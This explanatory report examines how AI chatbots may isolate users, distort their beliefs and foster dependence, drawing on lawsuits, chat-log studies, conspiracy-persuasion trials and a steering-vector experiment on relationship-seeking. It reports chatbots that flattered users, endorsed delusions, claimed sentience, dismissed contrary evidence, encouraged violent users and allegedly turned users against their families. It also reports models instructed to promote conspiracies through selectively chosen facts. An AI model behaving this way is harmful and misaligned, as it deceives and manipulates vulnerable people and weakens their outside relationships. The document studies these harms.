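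Some of the chatbots in the transcripts helped users with their human relationships. One user repeatedly consulted a persona called Psychologist, which helped the user write supportive messages to a boyfriend during conflicts with him. That user was among the 12 with a recorded harm, so a conversation that harms someone may also help keep them in touch with other people.

### What families allege

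The most detailed accounts of chatbots turning people against outsiders come from lawsuits filed to win damages. Most plaintiffs are users or their families, but some are US states.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, she alleges that he became deeply attached to a persona on the app, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities. She also alleges that he left his school basketball team and spent more and more time alone in his room. Her allegation is mainly that the app crowded out his offline life. Depression can also make a teenager withdraw, and separating its effects from the app's would take a careful timeline.

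Character.AI said it was heartbroken by his death and announced new safety features. In court, it argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She did not rule on whether the allegations were true, and a jury is unlikely to do so because Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle.

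Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant and mother in Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails, work tasks and car costs, and died by suicide in June 2025. Lawyers acting for her young son allege that ChatGPT told her she was a genius and a prophet, and that it knew and understood her better than any human could. AL.com's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026) reports their claim that it systematically isolated her from her partner, friends, family and community. She stopped answering her employer, lost her job and spent several days in a psychiatric ward in April 2025. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT kept encouraging her beliefs afterwards.

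AL.com quotes several messages in which ChatGPT praised Madison or encouraged her sense of mission, but none in which it criticised her partner or friends. The 50-page complaint may contain critical messages, or the claim of isolation may be her lawyers' interpretation. A chatbot can lower someone's opinion of other people without criticising them, by telling her that it understands her better than they do. But psychosis also often causes people to withdraw, so Madison's loss of contact alone does not show that ChatGPT isolated her.

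In *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman*, Dupré (2026) counts more than two dozen lawsuits over extended use of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond to Dupré's questions about the woman's case. In a general statement about such cases, the company says that it keeps improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support. It also says that courts need the full picture. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his loved ones. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in some conversations and still undermine a user's trust in his family in others.

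Other lawsuits allege that ChatGPT undermined users' relationships more directly. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions, helped direct them at her and taught him to trust only the chatbot, and OpenAI's statement did not address the merits of the claim. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT isolated a man from relatives who were urging him to get medical care. Tech Justice Law says in another suit that ChatGPT convinced Hannah Madden that her friends were not real.

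The case of Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, suggests how a chatbot could isolate someone without any plan to do so. Her mother alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT criticised Alice's partner and encouraged Alice to keep chatting. JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) reports her mother's claim that the replies validated Alice's sense of being abandoned and alone. But KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* reports that, according to the same lawsuit, ChatGPT suggested a crisis hotline more than once, though it agreed with Alice when she said that hotlines were not helpful.

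People mostly tell a chatbot about their partners and parents when they are upset with them. A sycophantic model that agrees with each complaint will therefore criticise the people closest to the user, even if it would have agreed just as readily with praise. Cheng and colleagues support part of this with experiments in which sycophantic models made people less willing to make up after a conflict. This is better evidence of cause than any of the lawsuits provide, although being slow to apologise after one argument is much less serious than cutting off one's family.

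### When the chatbot is right about the relative

Suppose Maria, whose partner regularly checks her phone, describes her week to ChatGPT. It replies that his behaviour is abusive and that she should think about leaving him. This is good advice, but it fits a literal reading of the definition of isolation because it reduces her trust in someone outside the conversation.

The effect on Maria's other relationships is a better guide. If the chatbot suggests calling her sister or a domestic violence service, she may lose contact with one person but regain it with several. If it says that her sister never really understood her either, but that she can always talk to ChatGPT, she has reason to worry. If a woman's partner has already cut her off from everyone else, a chatbot might be her only remaining source of an outside view, as the ally was for Asch's students.

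Counting relationships doesn't always work, though. A 17-year-old whose only relative is a violent father may have nobody for a while after leaving him, but leaving may still be right. It also matters whether anyone else could check the chatbot's reasons. Maria's sister could confirm that Maria's partner keeps her wages, but nobody could confirm or refute a claim that no one in Maria's life sees who she really is.

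The same support can do harm when the relatives are right. If ChatGPT agrees with a man who wrongly believes that his mother is spying on him, he may find it easier to ignore everyone who thinks he is ill. The chatbot has only his account, while a friend might have met the mother. Researchers could test whether a model tells such cases apart by giving it similar complaints from simulated users, with details that suggest abuse in some and paranoia in others. A model that always advised cutting off the relative, or always advised reconciling, would be right in some cases only by luck.

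Two of the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues describe show how varied the advice can be. In one, a man had just found out that his wife of twenty years had cheated on him. He found his AI companion's replies too vague and asked for something concrete, and it suggested that leaving her might help him heal. The advice may have been right, but the companion had heard only from the husband, who was heartbroken and demanding a firmer answer.

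A woman told her AI companion, Lexa, that her stepfather was violating the family's boundaries and that her mother was not supporting her. Lexa took her side but also helped her consider their views and encouraged her to talk to others. The woman replied that she had good friends but didn't understand how telling them about her problems would help. She couldn't afford a therapist, and she kept bringing her problems to Lexa.

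## Control of information

Isolation limits information even when nobody intends it to, because a woman who stops talking to her sister also stops hearing what her sister knows. Few groups can censor everything, but most have other ways to shape beliefs, and these can work even on members who still see their relatives and read newspapers.

### How groups do it without full censorship

The prisons Lifton studied came close to complete milieu control, because the authorities chose the newspapers, the cellmates and the subjects of discussion. At Jonestown, Jim Jones read the news over loudspeakers with his own commentary, and residents had few ways of checking it. A group whose members live in ordinary towns needs their cooperation to control what they read and hear. It can fill their evenings with meetings, give them its own publications and describe books that criticize it as spiritually dangerous,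 so that members choose to avoid them.

A group's private vocabulary can stop members from thinking a question through. Lifton called the stock phrases that do this "thought-terminating clichés". In the Chinese programmes, "bourgeois mentality" covered wanting to express oneself, considering other ideas and trying to be balanced about politics. A student who wondered whether a landlord had deserved his punishment could apply the label to his hesitation and drop the question. Private words also make it harder to talk to outsiders, since a member has to translate her problem before a relative can help. But nurses and chess players have private vocabularies too, so jargon alone is weak evidence of control. It matters more whether members can use the group's words to criticise the group.

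Some groups teach members to distrust their own doubts. Former members of the Unification Church have described learning to treat doubts as Satan's work and to drive them away by praying or chanting. A doubt would normally lead someone to check a claim, but a member who sees doubt as a sin works on her own faith instead.

A group can learn from confessions what will move each person. A leader can assure a woman who feels guilty about leaving her mother that the group's work will save her mother, and tell a man who fears being ordinary that God has chosen him. Jones's former aides said they had collected details about visitors, sometimes from the visitors' rubbish, so that he could seem to have learned about them by revelation. The details made his claim of special insight believable, and people who believed it had more reason to confide in him.

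Most of this evidence comes from former members and from Lifton's interviews, and nobody has measured how much each method adds.

### Keeping facts out and changing what they mean

A group can keep a fact from its members, or it can let them learn it and control how they interpret it. Censorship fails when a fact leaks, but control of interpretation can still work after a leak, and the leak can even strengthen it.

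For example, Ruth thinks it is 80% likely that her leader is honest, and then she reads an article accusing him of theft. If such an article is four times as likely to appear about a thief as about an honest man, her confidence should drop to 50%. But her group has taught her that the press attacks true prophets more than false ones, so she thinks the article is twice as likely to appear if he is honest. Her confidence rises to 89%, which is the correct result given that belief. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why giving a member critical news coverage may not change her mind.

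### What could take the place of censorship

A chatbot can't stop a user from opening another tab, so any control it has over information must come from what the user does and how the user interprets things.

A chatbot might narrow a person's sources of information through habit. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her rash, her lease and her boyfriend may stop looking elsewhere because the answers are quick and usually good. People have always had favourite newspapers, but a newspaper can't answer questions about her boyfriend, and other people can read and criticise the same articles. If a chatbot helps her develop a theory, she might be the only person who ever sees it.

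A chatbot's memory could serve some of the same purposes as confession in a high-demand group. A chatbot that remembers what a user has disclosed can fit its answers to her worries, even if no one planned to exploit them. It may also claim special insight into hidden truths or into the user, who may then discount people who disagree. Two studies of chat logs provide evidence on how often such things happen and what they look like.

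### 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, then at Anthropic, had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy. To protect users' privacy, language models read and rated the conversations. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

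- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether he is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or words, for instance by sending a partner whatever message the AI drafts.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. The other two occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with the same rate as Claude and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

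Personal subjects were riskier. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. The overall rates look low partly because about 40% of all the conversations with Claude were about software.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, followed by Claude giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. Claude seldom misled people by inventing things. These users' beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Most users asked for validation and built on it, and in most clusters of similar conversations the claims escalated.

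In one cluster, users described persecution by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies. The AI answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. It confirmed an interpretation of these events, much as Ruth's group supplied her with an interpretation. No one had to hide or invent a fact, because the glitches may well have happened.

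### Why potential is not measured harm

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" by comparing it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions, so he has the potential to mislead her badly, whether or not he does. Similarly, a conversation in which Claude tells a woman that her partner is manipulative can receive a high rating for potential even if the partner is manipulative or she ignores the answer.

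Researchers looked separately for signs that a conversation had actually distorted a user's beliefs or actions, such as regret or steps taken because of a false belief. They found these signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those with distorted beliefs still held them. Others had sent messages the AI wrote and regretted it at once, typically with phrases like "It wasn't me."

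Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low because many people never come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. That is plausible, but rating errors could also make the figures too high. If the rater wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would add up to 0.05% of all conversations. In a check against human readers, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of theirs, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The figures are good enough to show that such conversations are uncommon and concentrated in personal subjects, but not to give an exact rate.

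The study also rated each conversation separately, so if a man's beliefs changed a little in each of fifty conversations, all fifty might have received mild ratings.

### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values, but regret was one of the signs the rater used to identify those cases.

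This is what one would expect if people usually don't notice they have been misled. It doesn't prove that they prefer misleading answers, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and a change in who leaves them could explain why flagged conversations became more common in this sample, particularly from about June 2025.

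Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, also called a reward model, to find out whether training would reward such conversations. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited bad answers, such as requests for a moral verdict, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one from varying numbers of these answers.

If 30% of the answers took over the user's judgement, a preference model that always scored them below the others would pick one from a set of four less than 1% of the time, because all four would have to be of that kind. A model whose scores didn't depend on this trait would pick one 30% of the time, regardless of the size of the set.

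Anthropic's standard preference model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate substantially, even though Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The preference model therefore lacked the strong preference that the thumbs-up ratings seem to suggest, but it also gave users little protection. The model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

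### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, instead studied a few people in detail. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The users or their families supplied the logs. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists had already written about some of them. The researchers read samples of the logs, developed 28 labels, and used a language model to apply them to every message.

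They also had people label 560 of the messages without seeing the model's answers. The last column below shows how often most of these people agreed when the model applied a label.

| What the chatbot's message did | Average share of each person's chatbot messages | Flagged messages that human readers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user in a way that endorsed their views | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
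| Gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied sentience or feelings | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Claimed to understand or support the user as nobody else did | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Dismissed evidence against the favoured belief | 2.7% | None flagged in the check |

The figure for claims of sentience is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance could be several times too high. Moore and colleagues report that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, although the caption to their chart gives the figure as more than 70%. They counted summarising what the user had just said as sycophancy. Therapists also do this, so the total includes some fairly innocent replies.

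Individual stories show how the substitutes for censorship can combine. One user showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' opinions that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something "they have worked very hard to suppress". Ruth's group taught her something similar about the press. Another user came to believe, after an incorrect explanation of physics, that they had invented a way to see the future. The chatbot praised their decision to notify space agencies.

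A false premise became most dangerous when a user was thinking about violence. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill people there. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her before taking revenge, and did not question whether she had been killed. The chatbots encouraged the user in response to about a third of the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, although one passage of the paper gives 17%. Only two participants had written five or more such messages, so these rates mostly describe them.

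After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer than after other messages at the same relative point. It was more than twice as long after either side declared romantic interest. The claims may have kept people talking, but someone who is already fascinated by the idea of a conscious AI will probably both ask about it and stay longer.

### What a sample chosen for harm can show

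These logs are good evidence that such conversations happen. Unlike the selected quotations in a lawsuit, they show what was written and in what order. They can't show how many users have such conversations. Every log in the final set contained signs of delusion because Moore and colleagues excluded those that didn't.

The study also had no comparison group. GPT-4o sent most of the messages whose source the researchers could identify, and it may have praised contented users just as often. A better test would compare the 19 with people who talked to the same model for just as long and came to no harm. If both groups received the same praise, it could still have harmed the most susceptible people, but it would not explain why only the 19 were harmed.

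Two of the 19 participants supplied 48% of the messages. Averaging across people prevents those two from dominating the percentages, but the sample is still small, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in the logs from GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two models.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots have talked many conspiracy theorists partly out of their beliefs, although people often assume that conspiracy theorists ignore evidence, and Ruth's example shows how they could.

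*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 2,193 US adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. A model restated the belief in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a chatbot argued against the belief. The first trial used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

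| What participants received | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First trial** | |
| A conversation using evidence | 10.9 |
| The same, with instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| The same, after a warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The same, presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| A conversation that tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
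| **Second trial** | |
| A conversation using evidence | 14.6 |
| One message written for that participant | 11.8 |
| A conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Most participants still leaned towards their theory at the end. But in the second trial, 23% of those who had leaned towards it before the evidence-based conversation leaned against it afterwards, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about something else. In an earlier experiment from 2024, the change was still there two months later.

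In the first trial, removing the evidence made by far the largest difference. The trial could detect only large differences, so warmth may have helped a little, but participants didn't need a relationship with the chatbot to change their minds. Belief in the theory weakened even among people who distrusted AI and those whose friends and family mostly shared it. The second result is relevant to groups, although agreeing with a theory is a much weaker tie than living with fellow believers, and none of those friends took part in the conversation.

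An AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a language model reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used less evidence than usual and more often reminded people how little anyone knew. Participants in the Trump experiment were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later, but those in the Kirk experiment were just as suspicious as the comparison group about a later church shooting.

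The same experiments suggest why hearing a person's confessions might make it easier to change their mind. The conversations reduced belief by about 6 points more than a fixed list of facts did. Unlike the list, the chatbot could respond to each person's own reasons, but it also had more chances to persuade them. Neither experiment tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive by remembering a person's disclosures for months.

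### Chatbots told to mislead

By responding to a person's reasons, a chatbot can strengthen or weaken their belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes.

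Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11 points. When it had to stick to the truth, the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. But misleading people did not require many false statements. Even in the most accurate quarter of the ordinary model's misleading conversations, belief rose by 11.5 points. The chatbot could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context, a form of control that fact-checking individual sentences won't catch.

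Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies have since released later models, but the contrast shows that a model capable of misleading people can still refuse to do so.

The effect was easy to reverse. After a second conversation corrected the first GPT-4o chatbot's false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. But the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them and supplied the correction straight away. Someone who has spent months on a private theory may have nobody to tell them they were misled or to correct the false claims.

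It is unclear whether people prefer a chatbot that misleads them or one that corrects them. In the first two experiments, participants thought the misleading one gave stronger arguments and more new information. But when all four experiments were pooled, excluding conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, the correcting one was rated higher.

### A closed group and a chatbot that agrees too readily

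Researchers told the chatbot to disagree in the trials that corrected false beliefs, whereas users in the chat logs usually wanted agreement. The same technology can therefore correct or entrench a false belief, depending on its instructions, its training and how the user asks.

A closed group uses its doctrine to pull different people towards the same beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot mostly strengthens the beliefs each user already has, although the shared themes of spiralism suggest that some models also tend towards particular ideas. A group has to discredit outside evidence, as Ruth's did, but a chatbot user can go wrong simply by giving the chatbot's agreement too much weight.

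Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot agrees with his theory on three separate evenings. If the chatbot would agree with 95% of true theories and 90% of false ones, its agreement is very weak evidence, and his estimate should rise only to about 1.2%. But if he believes the chatbot agrees with only 20% of false theories, and treats each evening as fresh evidence, his estimate will rise to 52%. These numbers are also made up. The chatbot would have raised his estimate without giving him any new facts or limiting what he could read.

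A group is harder to escape than a chatbot in one respect, because a member with doubts must raise them with people who may punish her for it. A chatbot user can open a new conversation, leave out his history and ask for the best case against his theory. The correction trials suggest that this could work well, but it works badly if he asks another agreeable model the same leading question. In one cluster that Sharma and colleagues describe, users who believed they were cosmic beings cited answers from several AI systems as further proof.

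## Manufactured dependence and pressure not to leave

People who have begun to doubt a group or a partner often stay because they don't see how they would manage alone. Sometimes they couldn't manage alone, and needing someone is not in itself a sign of control. A woman with type 1 diabetes needs the doctor who prescribes her insulin, but he didn't cause her diabetes, and she can take her records to another clinic. If he told her that every other clinic would get her dose wrong and refused to teach her to check her own blood sugar, he would be making her more dependent on him than her illness requires.

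That extra need is manufactured dependence. Identifying it requires asking who removed the person's alternatives or weakened her confidence. Maria's partner does both by keeping her wages and telling her she is stupid.

A man who has no friends when he installs Replika may come to need it badly, but the app did not cause his isolation. If it then tells him that nobody else will ever understand him, and he stops answering invitations, the app has created part of his need. Dependence that comes from habit is harder to classify. Someone who has ChatGPT write all his difficult emails for two years may no longer trust himself to write one, even if it never discouraged him from trying, just as drivers who rely on satnavs lose confidence with maps.

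### Rusbult's investment model

The social psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed a model of why people stay in relationships, including unhappy ones. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, writes it as a simple sum:

commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investment

Satisfaction is the benefits a person gets from the relationship, minus its drawbacks and minus what she has come to expect from relationships in general. Her alternatives include other partners, friends, family and living alone. Investments are things she would lose by leaving. She puts some directly into the relationship, such as time, effort and secrets. Others become tied to it over the years, such as mutual friends, possessions and shared memories.

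Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 9, her alternatives at 2 and her investment at 8. Her commitment is 3 − 2 + 8 = 9. A happier woman with satisfaction of 7, alternatives of 6 and investment of 3 scores only 4. These invented numbers illustrate the model's main point, that someone can be miserable and firmly committed at the same time. Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998) call satisfaction, alternatives and investment "bases of dependence".

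Rusbult tested the model on 34 students who had recently started dating someone. They filled in a questionnaire every 17 days for seven months. Commitment grew as satisfaction and investment rose and as alternatives got worse. Changes in the relationship's drawbacks made little difference. Students whose partners left them showed what Rusbult called entrapment. Their satisfaction had grown relatively little, but their alternatives had declined and they had kept investing heavily. This pattern comes from only a handful of people, since just ten of the relationships ended.

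The general model has much more support. Across 202 samples totaling about 50,000 people, commitment correlated at 0.65 with satisfaction, 0.53 with investment and −0.43 with the quality of alternatives. Commitment may cause some of this correlation, since people who are already committed may stop noticing alternatives.

Each technique in the earlier sections can change at least one of the three terms. Rusbult did not study these techniques, so the matches below follow from their definitions.

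| Technique | Term it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Love bombing | Raises satisfaction | The relationship begins with far more affection than the person expected |
| Incremental commitment | Raises investment | Each step adds time, money or secrets that she would lose by leaving |
| Isolation | Lowers alternatives | She has fewer people to confide in or stay with |
| Control of information | Makes alternatives look worse | She learns to see outsiders as hostile or damned |
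| Manufactured dependence | Lowers alternatives | She has no income of her own, or believes that she couldn't cope alone |

Investments and poor alternatives together cover most of what Zablocki meant by exit costs. But a happily married couple who buy a house and stop considering other partners have also raised their investments and reduced their alternatives, and neither has controlled the other. Although the model predicts who will stay, commitment scores alone can't show whether someone else deliberately raised a person's investments or reduced their alternatives.

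### Women at a domestic violence shelter

The investment model uses a woman's circumstances to explain why she stays with an abusive partner, whereas early writers on domestic violence often explained it by her character. Some believed that she had a conscious or unconscious need for pain and punishment, according to Anderson and Saunders's (2003) review of research on leaving abusive partners.

Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, analyzed intake interviews from a shelter for battered women. Women felt more committed to their partners if they had poor economic alternatives, had invested more (for instance by marrying), or had suffered less severe abuse. More committed women were more likely to go straight back to their partners. According to Rhatigan (2002), in *Effect of Received Social Support on Battered Women's Commitment*, commitment also predicted whether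 the women were with their partners three months, six months and a year later.

The link with economic alternatives is the most relevant to manufactured dependence, because a partner can make a woman dependent by taking her wages or making her give up her job. We can't tell from the interviews how many of the men had done this. A woman whose partner made her give up her job would look the same in the data as one who had no job before she met him.

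*Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships* (Rhatigan and Axsom, 2006) confirmed that all three terms contribute separately, with satisfaction contributing the most. But *Leaving an Abusive Dating Relationship*, which followed 169 young women with abusive partners, found that a rival model, the theory of planned behaviour, fitted the results better. That theory predicts what a woman will do from her intentions, which depend partly on her attitude to leaving and partly on what she thinks other people expect of her. If the theory is right, a sister's opinion may affect whether Maria leaves, even if the sister can't offer her a place to stay.

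Rhatigan's own study suggests that practical help, such as a place to stay, matters too. She asked 51 women in nine shelters what help they had received from the people around them. Women who had received more material help and services were less committed to their abusive partners. Concern, advice and shared leisure time had no detectable link with commitment. The sample is small, and women who were already less committed may have looked harder for practical help. Still, a chatbot can supply any amount of concern and advice but cannot give anyone a place to sleep, so it may do less than a friend could to weaken a woman's commitment to an abusive partner.

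Some women also stay because leaving is dangerous. *When Ending the Relationship Doesn't End the Violence* (Fleury, Sullivan and Bybee, 2000) reports that more than a third of the women interviewed over the two years after they left a shelter were assaulted by a former partner in that time. The investment model has no separate term for this danger, but a threat of violence makes every alternative to staying worse. A woman who takes the threat seriously may be judging her situation correctly.

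### Attachment to a frightening person

Some women who escape an abusive man still miss him. Donald Dutton and Susan Painter attributed this to "traumatic bonding", a strong attachment that forms when one person has much more power than another and intermittently mistreats them. Between the bad periods, the man is kind or at least leaves the woman alone, so her relief comes from the same person as her fear. The interrogators Biderman described similarly mixed threats with occasional favours.

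For *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993), Dutton and Painter interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence, and interviewed them again six months later. By then, the women's attachment to their former partners had fallen by only about 27%. The amount of abuse, how intermittent it had been and the imbalance of power together accounted for 55% of the variation in how attached the women still were.

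That is a strong statistical relationship, but all 75 women had already left, so it is little evidence of whether intermittent abuse keeps people from leaving. The women also described the abuse from memory. Someone who still loves a man may recall the good weeks more clearly, which would make the abuse seem more intermittent than it was. The result also fits poorly with the shelter study, where women who had suffered worse abuse were less committed. Severe abuse might drive women to leave while alternating cruelty and kindness keeps them attached, but neither study tested this.

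According to a later review, *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding*, clinicians have observed such attachments in partner abuse, child abuse, hostage-taking, trafficking and cults, but no theory of how they form is widely accepted. The encyclopedia article *Traumatic Bonding* says that research on them has not been rigorous enough for definitive findings.

The social psychologist Alexandra Stein gives a related account of high-demand groups based on attachment theory, in which a frightened person seeks out someone who seems protective, as a child runs to a parent. Stein argues that when a leader frightens his followers and has separated them from everyone else they might turn to, they seek comfort from the person they fear. They can neither get away nor calm down, and they struggle to think clearly about the leader. This would explain why isolation matters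 so much, since a follower with a trusted friend outside the group could turn to that friend for comfort instead. Stein's evidence comes mainly from case studies and former members, including her own experience in a political group. Like Lalich's two cases, it can't show how common such attachments are.

An AI companion can imitate the intermittent part. The woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments and made her win him back experienced something like it. But he had no power over her home, income or safety, and both theories treat power or fear as essential. Neither theory would explain attachment to a chatbot that is merely pleasant.

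### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial of that kind of attachment. They wanted to vary how strongly an AI sought a relationship without changing anything else. Participants can talk a chatbot out of following written instructions, so the researchers changed the model's internal calculations instead.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length. The researchers replace the activations h at one layer with h + λv. The multiplier λ sets the strength of the effect, and a negative value pushes the model in the opposite direction.

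To find the vector v, Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoidant ones more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, disclosed more about itself over time and expressed an interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. When simulated users asked it to change its manner, the steered model hardly changed, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

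The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the AI. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparing one session with a month of sessions gives weaker evidence than comparisons within the trial.

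In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because interest in the relationship-seeking versions had faded and people had gradually warmed to the others. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

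Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and slightly faster with more strongly relationship-seeking versions. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

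Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a distinction from research on addiction. A smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys much. The comparison is reasonable, but the changes were small. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a daily routine that paid £12 an hour. Losing the routine could explain some of the rise in every group, but not why distress was higher with the friendlier versions.

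As a behavioural measure, the trial let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session. Averaged over all strengths, though, the relationship-seeking versions got no more goodbyes than the others, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Saying goodbye may reflect politeness as much as attachment.

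Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people would land in that group by chance because ratings vary from week to week, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

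This attachment brought no measurable benefit. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no difference to emotional health, a combined measure of mood, anxiety and wellbeing, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out effects larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. They also made no clear difference to loneliness and social connection. Conversations lifted people's mood for a while, but the lift shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, because the policy group seemed to improve while the emotional group stayed where it was. This interpretation depends on the single-session group, which was not randomly assigned.

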